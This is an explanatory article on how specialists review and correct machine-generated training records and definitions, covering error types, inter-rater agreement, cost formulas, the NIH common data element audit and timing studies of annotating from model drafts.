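# Expert validation of synthetic training data: when specialists need to correct machine-generated records, and what it costs

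## What expert validation involves and how its cost is counted

In expert validation of synthetic training data, a specialist reads machine-generated training examples and approves, corrects or rejects them before a model learns from them. For a long time people wrote or labelled most training examples by hand, but language models now do much of that work. They are fast and cheap, and in medicine they offer a way round the privacy rules that keep real patient records from most developers. They also make mistakes that a layperson would not notice. Finding those mistakes takes a specialist such as a physician, pathologist or financial analyst, whose time costs far more than running the model.

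A synthetic record is a training example whose content, label or both came from a model or program. The label is the answer that goes with the content, such as the diagnosis for a clinic note. A label that a developer treats as correct, whether to train a model or to score one, is a reference label. The expert's check depends on which part the machine made. If a model only labelled a real note, the expert can check the label against the note. If the model also invented the patient, there is no real patient to check against, and the expert can only judge whether the case is consistent and whether such a patient could exist.

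### Errors for software and errors for clinicians

A short generated note might describe a 31-year-old woman who is thirty weeks pregnant. Her blood pressure was normal at her first antenatal visit, but today it is 152/94 mmHg and she has a headache. The plan is to start ramipril and see her again in four weeks. The label is "essential hypertension", the ordinary long-term kind of high blood pressure.

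Suppose first that the model had recorded the blood pressure as 152/94 kPa. Clinics measure blood pressure in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), and 152 kPa is about 1,140 mmHg, far more than a human body can produce. A program that checks for the permitted unit or range would catch this error immediately and at almost no cost.

With the right unit, a basic set of checks finds no fault at all. The number is in range and the label is a valid diagnosis. A doctor or midwife sees trouble straight away. High blood pressure that first appears this late in pregnancy is not essential hypertension. Together with a headache it raises the suspicion of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication that needs assessment the same day, and ramipril belongs to a class of drugs that can harm the fetus. A model trained on this record would learn the wrong diagnosis, the wrong drug and the wrong urgency. (A programmer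 could add a rule against ramipril in pregnancy, but somebody with clinical knowledge has to think of the rule first.)

*Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments*, a literature review, defines conformance as compliance with the expected format, completeness as the absence of missing data points, and plausibility as the possibility that a value is true given the other values and the order of events. For example, a date of birth must come before a date of treatment. Correctness, meaning freedom from error, is a separate property. Software checks the first three well. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records*, for instance, tests plausibility by counting the values that fall within a biologically possible range.

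High scores on such checks are easy to overinterpret. *Migrating longitudinal African mental health data* describes a project that ran thousands of automatic checks on real (not synthetic) research data. The data passed 98% of the checks overall and 100% of the plausibility checks, meaning that no value fell outside its logical limits. The pregnant woman's record could also pass every plausibility check, despite its wrong diagnosis.

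Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues (2026), in *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes*, describe a dataset from England's health service for which the language model GPT-4o invented hospital patients and wrote the notes of their stays. Software checked that each output was valid JSON, a structured data format, and that each patient's events were in time order. Clinicians who read the notes found problems these checks did not cover. The notes did not record anyone ruling out "red-flag" symptoms, the warning signs of something serious. Some patients had sepsis with no identified cause, and the headings and abbreviations looked unlike those in real notes.

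One fault in that project was that GPT-4o gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy. Each patient was believable, so only a reader who went through many records and knew roughly how common the allergy is would notice the problem. An expert who approves records one at a time may well miss this sort of error. The team now draws allergies at random according to their national frequency and gives the result to the model.

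### Ways to review

A team has to decide which records the expert sees and what the expert does with them. Full review covers every record. A sample audit covers a random sample and uses it to estimate the error rate of the whole dataset, with a margin of error that depends on the sample size. Triage covers only records that a program has flagged, for example because they broke a rule or because a model was unsure of its answer. A sample audit repairs very few faulty records, since most of them are outside the sample. Triage repairs more for the same hours, but flagged records aren't typical, so their error rate can't be used to estimate that of the dataset.

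Editing, in which the expert corrects whatever is wrong with a record, is the most laborious form of validation. Accept-or-reject review is quicker: the expert discards faulty records and the model generates replacements. This works when the whole record is synthetic, but it works badly when the label is attached to a real scan or a real patient's note, since there may be few of these. Discarding failures also skews the dataset towards easy cases if the model fails mostly on difficult ones.

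Editors and accept-or-reject reviewers both see the machine's answer before forming their own. A label that a model drafts for a person to accept or change is called a pre-annotation, and its pull on the reviewer's judgment is called anchoring, which researchers have measured in experiments. Blind recomputation avoids anchoring by having the expert work out the answer without seeing the machine's, after which someone compares the two. However, the expert has to do the whole job again, and the method needs comparable answers, such as a dose, a risk score or a diagnosis. A mismatch between two-page notes means little, because two physicians will never write the same one.

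Developers can also use expert comments to improve the generator instead of correcting individual records. Poulett and colleagues mostly took this approach. Clinicians read notes over several rounds, and the team used their comments to rewrite the model's instructions. One good comment then improves every later record, though no expert has approved any particular one. The team plans a "Gold" dataset with clinician review but has so far released only a "Silver" one without it, covering 70 patients with roughly 20 to 50 notes each.

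### What a correction rate measures

The correction rate is the share of reviewed records, or of fields within them, that the reviewer changes. If every record has twenty fields and the reviewer changes one field in each, the rate is 100% by record and 5% by field.

The correction rate is not the same as the machine's error rate, because a correction can reflect a clinician's taste or information the model never had. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 patient visits in which a clinician edited a note drafted from the recorded conversation by a commercial "ambient scribe". They sort edits by whether they change clinical content or only wording and layout, whether the material given to the model supports them, and whether they would suit clinicians generally or reflect one person's taste. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained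 at least one change that the model's input did not support. Such a change can be correct even though the model could not have produced it from its input, for example if the clinician had seen a lab result that the model never received.

This matters for training as well as for bookkeeping. Real edits of this kind are private, so Jeong and colleagues simulated them on 5,821 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a public research database. Three small open models drafted summaries of each stay, and a stronger model, GPT-5.5, revised the drafts towards the summary a clinician had written. The researchers then trained the three small models on the revised versions and measured their downstream performance, meaning how well they did on separate test material. All three models produced summaries closer to the clinicians' but also made more claims that the patients' notes did not support. Qwen-2.5-7B's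 score on a five-point accuracy scale fell from 3.39 to 1.94.

Undoing the unsupported edits before training kept most of the gain and removed most of the damage. Nurse practitioners who compared outputs for ten admissions broadly agreed. They judged the untrained model better grounded in the notes than the model trained on raw edits in 80% of cases, and the model trained on supported edits at least as well grounded as the untrained one in 90%. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the sample was small and the edits were simulated. But the mechanism is simple enough that it probably applies to any project in which the reviewer has information the model was not given.

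### Agreement between experts

Experts also disagree with each other. When Jeong and colleagues asked three nurse practitioners whether each edit was a general improvement or a personal preference, all three agreed on only 16 of 25 edits. Careful projects therefore have two or more reviewers check some of the same records and report inter-rater agreement.

The plain percentage of matching verdicts flatters the reviewers, because two people who accept nearly everything will match most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual remedy for two raters, subtracts the luck:

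κ = (a − h) / (1 − h)

Here *a* is the observed share of matching verdicts, and *h* is the share expected if each rater gave each verdict as often as they actually did, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two physicians each read the same 100 records. Both accept 70, both reject 20, and they disagree on the other 10, with each accepting five that the other rejects. So *a* is 0.90. Each physician accepts 75% and rejects 25%, so *h* is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.625. Kappa is then 0.275 / 0.375, or about 0.73, which counts as "substantial" agreement on the usual verbal scale.

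If the records are better, the two physicians might both accept 89, both reject 1, and again split on 10. They still match on 90%, but because each now accepts 94%, *h* rises to 0.887 and kappa drops to 0.11, which counts as "slight" agreement. This is the kappa paradox: when one verdict is rare, kappa can be low even though the raters nearly always match. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) describe it in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* and therefore warn against comparing kappa values between studies. An alternative, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and gives about 0.89 in this example.

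The paradox is especially likely to arise with synthetic records that have already passed software checks. In another part of the work by Jeong and colleagues, three nurse practitioners judged whether 25 simulated edits were reasonable. All three approved 22 of the edits and two of the three approved the other 3, so 72 of the 75 verdicts were favourable. Yet Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's for more than two raters, is slightly below zero on those counts, which on its own would suggest that the reviewers were guessing. A report of agreement therefore needs to include the raw percentages and the share of rejections alongside the coefficient. None of these figures establishes that the reviewers were right, since they can make the same mistake.

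### The cost of an accepted record

The average cost of a record that ends up in the training set is

c = g + f(r + pe)w

where *g* is the cost of generating the record, *f* the share of records that an expert reviews, *r* the time to read one, *p* the correction rate among those reviewed, *e* the extra time to edit a record that needs it, and *w* the expert's wage. The formula assumes that the reviewer mends every faulty record and discards none.

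In this illustrative example, an expert who earns $100 an hour reviews every machine-generated record. Reading a record takes 2 minutes, and one in five needs editing, which takes another 12. Writing a record from scratch takes the same expert 10 minutes, and the cost of generation is negligible. Review therefore averages 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.4 minutes, or $7.33, per record, compared with $16.67 for writing one from scratch. The two costs are equal when 2 + 12*p* = 10, where *p* is the share of records that need editing, which gives a correction rate of two thirds. Above that rate, writing from scratch is cheaper.

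Editing a record takes longer here than writing one, which can happen because the editor has to find the fault, work out what the record was supposed to say, and fix everything else that depended on it (in the pregnancy note, the label, the drug and the follow-up date). A sensible reviewer might instead replace a bad record with a new one written in 10 minutes, which would raise the break-even point to 80%.

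Reviewers can use the same arithmetic to choose between editing and rejecting a faulty record. If the reviewer discards faulty records and reads replacements until one passes, each accepted record costs (g + rw) / (1 − p), which amounts to 2.5 minutes of reading in the example. Because generation costs so little here, correcting a record makes sense only if it takes less than 2.5 minutes or if the dataset needs that particular case.

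| Illustrative design | Expert minutes per record | Cost at $100 an hour | Faulty records left per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write every record from scratch | 10 | $16.67 | 0 |
| Review and edit every record | 4.4 | $7.33 | 0 |
| Review every record, reject and replace the faulty ones | 2.5 | $4.17 | 0 |
| Edit the 30% that a program flags, half of them faulty | 2.4 | $4.00 | 5 |
| Edit a random tenth | 0.44 | $0.73 | 18 |

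The zeros are right only if experts never make mistakes or miss a fault, which is optimistic. The formula also leaves out the cost of recruiting and training reviewers and writing their instructions, and it counts one reviewer per record.

Reading time is the example's most doubtful assumption. At a 20% correction rate, review stops being worth its cost once reading takes 7.6 minutes instead of 2. In the validation exercise with 25 edits, Jeong and colleagues' nurse practitioners spent 22.5 hours on 75 judgments, or 18 minutes each, because they had to read each edit against the draft, the revised version and the clinician's own summary. Three reviewers judged each edit, which adds up to 54 minutes per edit, or $90 at the example's wage. When they later compared whole summaries, each judgment took 20 minutes. Routine review is surely faster than these research exercises, in which care mattered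 more than speed, but 2 minutes is plausible only for a short record that the expert can judge without consulting other documents.

The time to write a record from scratch varies just as much. In *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed a developer of security tests whose experts needed up to 45 minutes to write one sample. When writing takes 45 minutes, the example's 2 minutes of reading and 12 minutes of editing would take less time even if every record needed correction.

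### How often people check

*A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 peer-reviewed studies, published between January 2020 and April 2025, that used language models to generate biomedical data. Its table marks 33 of the studies (55.9%) as involving humans, and the abstract of the 2025 preprint, *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation for Biomedical Research and Applications*, gives the same percentage. The review's text, however, puts the share with human evaluation at 44.1% and calls it a minority. That is the share of studies marked "No" in the table (26 of 59), so the text most likely swaps the two groups.

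At most 55.9% of the studies used expert validation. The table's column covers human involvement in generating the data or in evaluating the task, so a study could qualify because clinicians scored the finished model, even if no one had read the training records. Only 27.1% of the studies measured properties of the data itself. The pattern also appears outside medicine. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds that most evaluations of generated data look only at whether a model trained on it does better.

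Between May and August 2024, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who build generative AI and 10 specialists in responsible AI, across 14 organisations in the United States. The most common way of validating synthetic data was manual inspection, which the practitioners called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". One described generating a dataset and scrolling through it to see whether it made sense. A few ran small studies with doctors or other professionals, and one who worked on medical images had a resident doctor look at them. Another relied on the generating model's own confidence, counting anything above 90% as high quality, and admitted that this was circular.

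This yields no error rate because the records are not sampled at random, and the inspector is usually a developer rather than a domain expert. The interviews are more than two years old and were mostly with people who work with text, so current habits may differ, but the economics have not changed. Practitioners described validation as a constant bottleneck, and the formula shows why. A team can generate ten times as many records for ten times a very small *g*, but each extra record takes an expert as long to read as the last one. Kapania and colleagues recommend written criteria for reviewers and a deliberate search for rare and borderline cases. One interviewee, who knew the risks of skipping the checks, said that colleagues did not want to do them because everything was urgent.

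## Definitions of clinical measurements generated at the US National Institutes of Health

A team at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had experts audit about 42,000 machine-written records and reported the correction rate and the experts' speed. The records were common data elements, which are standard definitions of what medical studies measure. NIH describes a common data element as one question paired with rules for the allowable answers. In its example, the question is the patient's height and the answer must be a whole number of centimetres. A full entry also has a title, a description, a data type, a unit and a list or range of permissible values.

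Researchers need these definitions because studies name the same measurement differently. Marini, Long and colleagues (2026), in *RoP biomedical*, give the example of a common memory and thinking test whose total score is labelled "MoCA Total Score" in one large study, MOCATOTS in another and MOCA in a third. Researchers have to establish that the three columns mean the same thing before they can pool the data.

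The experts who checked these definitions did the same job as reviewers of synthetic training records. A model drafted several linked fields from little source material, and a specialist approved or corrected each one. However, the definitions describe data and are not training examples, and nobody trained a model on them to see whether the corrections helped. An error in a single record also matters more here, because a wrong unit in a definition affects every value in every column mapped to it, whereas a wrong training record is one bad example among thousands.

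Long, Ballard and colleagues described the project in an October 2024 preprint, *A new AI-assisted data standard accelerates interoperability in biomedical research*. A revised version, *A new AI assisted approach aligns data standards and accelerates interoperability*, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2026. The preprint gives a total of over 43,000 elements from 31 studies, but the table in both versions adds up to 42,379. Several of the "studies" are coding systems, such as the international list of diagnosis codes (ICD).

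### From a column header to a definition

The software starts with a column header and whatever information the study's data dictionary contains about it, which is often very little. It searches the existing definitions for a match, and an expert looks at the three best candidates. If one has the same meaning, the header becomes an alias of that definition; otherwise, OpenAI's GPT-4 writes a new one.

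GPT-4 fills in the fields one at a time, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next. For a header such as wbc_count, it first writes a full title, "white blood cell count". It uses the title to write a short description and a question, and then picks a data type. If the type is numerical, it proposes a unit, then uses the unit and the question to propose a permissible range. The model receives only headers and dictionaries, not patient data, so the project avoids most privacy problems.

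An early mistake in such a chain carries through to later steps. Long and colleagues describe the header IQ_CS_SCD_HR_EX, which GPT-4 expanded to "Interviewee's Clinical Survey Weeknight Exercise Hours" instead of the correct "Intake Questionnaire - Child Survey - School Day - Hours of Exercise". A question written from the wrong title would ask about weeknights instead of school days, and nothing in it would refer to children. An automatic check would miss the error because the unit would still be hours and the range would still look sensible.

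GPT-4 interpreted the header correctly after a person told it that the column came from an intake questionnaire comparing schoolchildren's exercise on school days and at weekends. Making that correction required knowledge of the study but no medical training. A cardiologist who hadn't seen the questionnaire might have done worse than the model, since HR usually means heart rate in a medical dataset.

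### What the 94% covers

The five auditors were two clinical data scientists, a medical doctor and two biomarker scientists, all of whom co-wrote the study. They found that 94.0% of the generated fields needed no manual revision, so 6% needed correction. These figures are averages across very different kinds of source.

| Source | Elements | Fields needing no revision |
|---|---|---|
| ICD diagnosis codes | 16,989 | 100% |
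| Clinical observations from an NIH research database | 12,437 | 100% |
| Definitions rated "qualified" in NIH's own repository | 6,308 | 83% |
| Clinical trial forms | 1,578 | 87% |
| Column headers from psychiatric studies, with no dictionary | 1,143 | 60% |
| A patient intake form | 282 | 33% |
| A nutrition database | 120 | 100% |

Diagnosis codes were easy because they came with good titles and the team assigned their permissible values (yes or no) by rule instead of asking the model. The two largest sources supply 69% of the elements, and the table's rounded figures show no corrections to them. Outside the coding systems and NIH's own definitions, 78% of fields passed when sources are weighted by their number of elements. Long and colleagues report a weighted figure of 90.8% for their less structured sources, which the table doesn't support unless the number of fields per element varied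 enormously.

The nutrition database and the intake form both had poor dictionaries, in which the definitions mostly repeated the titles. But the nutrition headers contained clues such as nutrients, units and time points, whereas the intake form used codes like A1 and F2txt. GPT-4 also did not recognize that "Qpd" meant a questionnaire on Parkinson's disease. The correction rate therefore depended heavily on how much information the source contained.

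Although 94% of fields passed, an estimated 22% of the definitions, or about 9,200, contain at least one error. Among definitions from sources other than the coding systems and NIH itself, the estimated share is 73%. These estimates use each source's own pass rate and assume that a definition has eight fields, each right or wrong independently of the others. Applying the overall 94% rate to every definition would put the share with errors at 39% (1 − 0.94⁸). That is too high, because sources with perfect scores hold 72% of the definitions, so at most 28% can contain an error.

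The true figures are probably lower, because a wrong title tends to cause errors in several fields of the same definition, so the errors fall in fewer definitions. If every faulty definition were wrong in every field, only about 6% of the collection would be affected. Neither version of the study reports how many definitions needed at least one correction, so the exact share is unknown.

The correction rate also leaves out some of the model's mistakes. GPT-4 often put the words "Permissible Values:" before a list of values despite instructions not to. The team removed such labels with scripts and did not count them as revisions. That is reasonable for measuring expert effort, because a bulk fix takes an expert almost no time per record, but it means 94% overstates how often the model's raw output was usable.

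### Units and permissible ranges

Units and ranges matter most for pooling data. The same white cell count can be recorded as 7 thousand per microlitre or 7,000 per microlitre, and a range written for one format will reject every value in the other. Long and colleagues do not break down errors by field, so readers cannot tell how often GPT-4 got a unit or range wrong.

The paper lists three kinds of error that called for revision. The first is a factual mistake, such as a wrongly expanded abbreviation. The second is inconsistency between fields, such as a question that asks for text when the permissible values are numbers. The third is an interpretation that is plausible in general but wrong for the particular dataset. Software could find many of the inconsistencies, but the other two kinds need someone who knows the field or the study. The paper doesn't give counts, so the share of corrections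 that required a specialist is unknown.

The related study *Enabling interoperability across disparate health data sources using Large Language Models* (2026) counted errors in a different task, matching existing variables to one another. It found 314 errors in 2,583 matches made by language models, or 12%. It attributed 42% of the errors to confusion about meaning, 28% to structural mismatches, and the rest to ambiguous or varying terminology.

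The NIH project's closest evidence on permissible values comes from a repeatability test. The team picked 25 definitions at random, had GPT-4 write them again with the same prompts, and asked experts whether the new versions meant the same as the old. Variable names were equivalent 76% of the time, titles 69%, permissible values 65% and descriptions 47%. Only 29% of the regenerated definitions matched on all four. When the team compared two of the runs, permissible values were the least consistent field, at 52% versus 72% for each of the others.

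A field that changes between runs isn't necessarily wrong, since two different ranges can both be defensible, but a standard should settle on one. If GPT-4 writes noticeably different definitions between runs and reviewers pass 94% of the fields they see, reviewers are probably accepting whichever reasonable version they are shown. Anchoring could contribute. Long and colleagues acknowledge this risk and rely on collaborative review by people from several disciplines to contain it, but reviewers who all see the same draft can all be biased in the same direction. Long and colleagues also did not measure agreement between reviewers, which they name as a gap.

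### Is it ten times faster?

Both versions of the study describe the method as an order of magnitude faster than existing practice. One expert could audit over 4,000 elements a week at peak and about 1,500 on average, compared with fewer than 400 a week written by hand.

| Method | Elements per expert per week | Minutes per element | Expert-weeks for 43,000 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | under 400 | over 6 | over 107 | – |
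| Audit, average | about 1,500 | 1.6 | 29 | 3.75 |
| Audit, peak | over 4,000 | under 0.6 | under 11 | 10 |

The tenfold claim holds only for the peak rate. At the average rate, the gain is a little under fourfold, or somewhat more if "fewer than 400" means, say, 300. A fourfold gain would still save a project of this size about 79 expert-weeks.

The peak rate came from ICD codes, which left the expert few fields to check because their titles already existed and a rule assigned their values. An expert working by hand could have used the same titles and rule, so part of the tenfold gain came from the coding system and simple programming rather than the language model. For the sparse dictionaries, where the model generated most of the content, the published article reports about 1,500 definitions a week.

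The preprint also gives an overall average of 1,500 a week, which is hard to reconcile with the rate of 4,000 a week for sources with perfect coding-system scores. If the experts audited those sources at 4,000 a week and everything else at 1,500, the whole collection would have taken about 16 expert-weeks, an average of 2,700 a week. The preprint calls the 1,500 an estimate, so it may be only a rough impression.

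The hand-made rate is even less certain. In their preprint, Long and colleagues attribute it to "internal tests" but do not say who took part, how many elements they wrote or from which sources. If the testers wrote definitions from obscure headers, comparing them with people auditing diagnosis codes is unfair to the manual method. The team did not run a controlled timing experiment, which would give comparable elements to experts with and without the machine's draft. It is also unclear whether the audit rates include the time spent looking up context for headers like IQ_CS_SCD_HR_EX or rewriting prompts, which could be considerable for the difficult sources.

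The peak rate, about 36 seconds per element, is still a useful estimate of reading time alone, because the diagnosis codes needed almost no editing. GPT-4's answers averaged 13 tokens, or about ten words, so even a definition with eight generated fields has only about 80 words. Most people would need about 20 seconds to read that, which leaves little time to think and none to look anything up. Better models than the June 2023 version of GPT-4 used in the project should lower the correction rate, but they can't reduce the 36 seconds much as long as an expert reads every definition. These rates do not apply to clinic notes, which take longer to read because they are many times longer.

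The model cost less than $1,000 in total, or under 2.4 cents per element. At the $100 an hour assumed in the earlier cost formula, an audit costs $2.67 per element on average, and writing an element by hand costs at least $10. Auditing 43,000 elements would take about $115,000 of expert time, more than a hundred times the model's cost.

### Approved definitions in use

An approved definition is useful only if it fits other people's data, so the team tested the definitions on columns from two large research programmes, one on Alzheimer's disease and one on Parkinson's, whose dictionaries it had kept out of the collection. At least two thirds of these unseen headers were not matched correctly. The abstract gives the share of correct matches as 32.4%, but the results section gives 25.8%. The table's figures for the four datasets come to about 26%, so the lower number is probably right.

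The collection already included definitions for the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a test of memory and thinking, and the specialists had left 93% of the fields in those definitions unchanged. Yet only 10 of the 56 headers in the Alzheimer's programme's own MoCA table matched. Of 27,660 distinct free-text complaints that emergency staff had recorded for arriving patients, 4.4% matched. The search software or gaps in the collection may explain these failures more than the definitions do, but a high pass rate in the audit did not guarantee that the definitions would connect many datasets.

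The matched columns also provide a partial test of the permissible values. In three of the four tables, 75% to 100% of the recorded values were in the approved set. In the fourth, an Alzheimer's symptom checklist, only 21.4% were. Long and colleagues attribute low scores like this to a policy of attaching unusual study-specific scales to existing definitions instead of creating new ones. The approved values may therefore have been correct even though they were wrong for that checklist.

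Conventional standards are slow to produce because researchers must also agree on them. Long and colleagues mention a pain research network whose working group took three to four months to select and define 800 elements. *Adopting common data elements for the National Trauma Research Repository* describes a two-day meeting at which 18 committee members, nine of them on video, settled on 11 elements. They were deciding what every trauma study should record, and all of them had to accept the result. NIH endorses a collection only if it has documented evidence of reliability and validity and a recommendation from a recognised NIH body. An expert who approves a definition in 96 seconds provides neither, so the audit replaces the work of drafting a standard but not the process of adopting it.

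The project has since grown to 1,328,973 elements, most of them imported from existing vocabularies. Marini and colleagues, who include several of the original team and work with the data company DataTecnica, released this version in 2026. It has columns for units and plausible ranges, but these are empty in many rows, including one for a blood antibody test that laboratories report as a concentration. At 1,500 elements a week, one expert would need 17 years to audit the release. The company promises human review "at scale" and says more than six person-years of expert work went into the collection. But the rows on display are marked "auto-matched", and specialists have probably not read most of the elements.

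## Does correcting a machine's draft save time?

The NIH team did not time its experts with and without the machine's drafts, but other researchers have made this comparison. Working from drafts took anywhere from less than half as long as working without them to two thirds longer. All of these studies used real text and had a model draft only the labels, so none measured the time needed to review wholly generated records.

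### Medication labels in hospital notes

The most relevant comparison for medicine, and one of the oldest, is *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (Goel, Gueta and colleagues, 2023). Seven people with medical backgrounds, ranging from medical assistant to attending physician, labeled the drugs in 216 hospital discharge summaries. They marked each drug's name, dose, route, frequency and duration, and linked the pieces that belonged together. The team classed three of them as experts based on their results on a set of trial notes, regardless of their qualifications.

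In the conventional process, one person labelled a note from scratch and an expert then corrected the labels. When Google's PaLM 2 model wrote the labels for an expert to correct, human time per note fell by 58%, from 26.7 minutes to 11.3.

Much of that saving comes from comparing two people's work with one person's. Many projects would pay an expert to label each note once. On the 93 notes that experts labelled from scratch, labelling took 16.2 minutes on average, while correcting PaLM 2's draft took 12.0. Correcting the draft therefore saved 26% of the time, or $7 a note at the $100 an hour assumed earlier. The 58% saving applies only to a project that would otherwise have paid for both human passes.

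The faster labels were about as accurate as those experts made from scratch. Goel and colleagues compared the labels with reference labels that predated the model, using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of marked labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that were marked). Experts scored 0.899 when correcting the model's draft and 0.900 when working from scratch. Non-experts working from scratch scored 0.792.

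Goel and colleagues also report that the benefit was larger for non-experts. However, they compared the 18.7 minutes a non-expert needed from scratch with the 10.8 minutes an expert needed to correct a draft. No non-expert corrected a draft, so the study can't show whether drafts help less skilled reviewers more.

The team deliberately made the drafts over-inclusive because it believed that deleting a wrong label is quicker than adding a missing one. It estimated that adding a label took about 17 seconds and changing an existing one about 21, while deleting one took no measurable time. But the estimate for deletions was so imprecise that they could have taken longer than additions, so the team's belief is plausible but unproven.

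By the same estimates, going through a note took 4.3 minutes before any additions or changes. If an expert needs 16.2 minutes to label a note from scratch, a draft saves time when it needs fewer than about 34 to 41 additions or changes, depending on the mix. The notes contained 84 labels on average, so a draft saved time if fewer than roughly 40% to 50% of the labels needed fixing.

### Opinions and emotions

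*AnnoABSA* (Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller but well-controlled test on restaurant reviews. For a sentence such as "The pizza was delicious", the annotator marks *pizza* as the thing judged and *delicious* as the opinion, then picks a category (food) and a sentiment (positive). The eight annotators were doctoral and master's students in computer science with experience of this kind of work. Each labelled 50 reviews with suggestions from Google's Gemma 3 model and 50 without, on separate days, and the researchers varied the order.

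Reviews took an average of 24.2 seconds with suggestions and 34.8 without, a saving of 30%. With only eight people, the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval implied by the published statistics is about 4 to 17.5 seconds saved. Hellwig and colleagues did not compare the quality of the two sets of labels, so some of the saving may have come from accepting wrong suggestions.

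*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes a less formal check with two annotators, who judged which emotions a piece of text might evoke. They first reviewed 40 fragments with a model's labels in view, then worked without them. Working without the labels took about 50% longer. The annotators had more practice by then, so inexperience can't explain the difference. The team went back to showing the model's labels for the next 160 fragments.

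### Nine rounds of medieval Latin

The largest reported gain in speed comes from a project with one annotator and no comparison against annotating without a machine's draft. *Correction as Annotation* (Pizzorno, 2026) covers 160 property inventories drawn up in Marseille between 1258 and 1446, in Latin mixed with Occitan. The task was to label each word's grammatical form and attach it to the word it depends on. In the phrase for a stone mortar, for example, the word for "of stone" attaches to the word for "mortar".

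In each of nine rounds, a parser (a program that does this analysis) drafted about 200 sentences. Pizzorno, a historian at Harvard, corrected them, and a new parser then learned from all the corrections so far. Time per sentence fell from 2.57 minutes in the first round to 0.50 in the last. The share of words and punctuation marks whose attachment Pizzorno changed fell from 54.3% and levelled off at between 14% and 18%.

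After 33 hours of work, the parser trained on the corrected data got 92% of attachments right on separate test sentences, compared with 48% for the existing parser that had drafted the first round.

The fivefold fall in time is harder to interpret. The first batch had more long sentences than the later ones, and time per token (a word or punctuation mark) fell about fourfold. Time also kept falling after the correction rate had stopped falling.

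| Round | Seconds per token | Attachments changed | Tokens with all grammatical tags right, drafting parser's test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9 | 54.3% | 57% |
| 5 | 6.9 | 14.1% | 67% |
| 9 | 3.8 | 18.0% | 90% |

Pizzorno changed slightly more attachments in the ninth round than in the fifth but needed 45% less time per token. Practice is the obvious explanation. Ten sentence patterns cover 44% of the inventories, so an annotator who has corrected a thousand of their sentences will recognise most of the next two hundred.

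But the correction rate doesn't include the grammatical tags, which Pizzorno also corrected for each word. The draft tags improved quickly in the same rounds, and this could account for some or all of the later gain. Because Pizzorno recorded only the total time for each round, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from better tags.

It is also unclear whether the drafts saved any time in the first round, when more than half the attachments were wrong. Pizzorno thinks correcting the drafts was still faster than labelling from scratch, but did not time the latter. Labelling 20 sentences from scratch in the first round and another 20 in the last would have taken about an hour and resolved most of this uncertainty.

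### News sentences with poor drafts

*Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller saving. The task came from FrameNet, a database of typical scenes, or "frames", such as buying something or moving somewhere. The annotator decides which frame each word evokes and marks the phrases that fill that frame's roles. More than one answer can be right. For example, in a sentence about children going to school, *school* may be a destination or an activity.

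Five annotators with intermediate experience labelled sentences from 12 Brazilian television news stories by hand. They then corrected draft labels from a parser called LOME for sentences they had not seen. The average time per sentence fell 13%, from 15.0 minutes to 13.0.

The results behind this average are very mixed. Working from drafts was faster for five of the 12 stories, slower for six and no different for one. In a 43-sentence story, the time fell from 19.2 to 3.2 minutes per sentence. If every sentence counts equally, leaving out that story turns the overall saving into a loss of about 50 seconds per sentence.

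The labels for that story were also the least complete after correction. They included 72% of the roles that FrameNet requires, compared with 93% when someone labelled the same story by hand. At least some of the apparent time saving may therefore have come from leaving out required roles.

The design probably favoured the drafts as well. Everyone worked by hand first, so they had more practice by the time they saw LOME's suggestions. Annotators also got new sentences in the second phase, so the two times for a story come from different people, who may work at different speeds.

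The saving was probably small partly because the drafts were poor. Annotators accepted only 7% of LOME's annotations unchanged, deleted 20% and edited most of the rest. The drafts did improve coverage, since annotators ended up with 24% more annotations per story than by hand. Belcavello and colleagues conclude that speed is not the best argument for using machine drafts.

In a 2009 experiment, Ines Rehbein and colleagues gave annotators some FrameNet sentences with no labels, some with labels drafted by a parser, and some with correct labels into which the researchers had planted errors. The parser's drafts had no statistically significant effect on annotation time. Annotators were faster with the drafts with planted errors than with unlabelled sentences, which suggests that a draft has to be fairly accurate before it saves time.

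### Crowdworkers who got slower

The largest of these experiments, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), found no time saving. It collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 crowdworkers, who are paid online workers and not domain experts. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that suggestions would make people faster.

The workers read short quotes from recorded community discussions and ticked the themes that applied. The main set of quotes came from New York conversations about health and vaccination during the pandemic and had 20 possible themes, such as mistrust of vaccines. A second set came from conversations in Boston. Five workers labelled each quote in each condition.

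| Quotes | Suggestions | Average seconds per quote |
|---|---|---|
| New York | None | 54.3 |
| New York | GPT-4's labels highlighted in the form | 66.2 |
| New York | GPT-4's labels listed under the quote | 78.0 |
| New York | The same list, described as coming from AI | 78.8 |
| New York | Llama 3.1's labels listed under the quote | 91.1 |
| Boston | None | 72.2 |
| Boston | GPT-4's labels listed under the quote | 84.4 |

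The comparison is slightly biased against the suggestions, because workers who saw them also had to rate how helpful and accurate they were. That extra question could explain the 12 extra seconds with highlighted labels, but it is a less convincing explanation for the 37 extra seconds with Llama's. The highlighted labels saved time only if the rating took more than 12 seconds per quote. The suggestions probably did not help much, though they may not have slowed anyone down either.

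### Anchoring and reference labels

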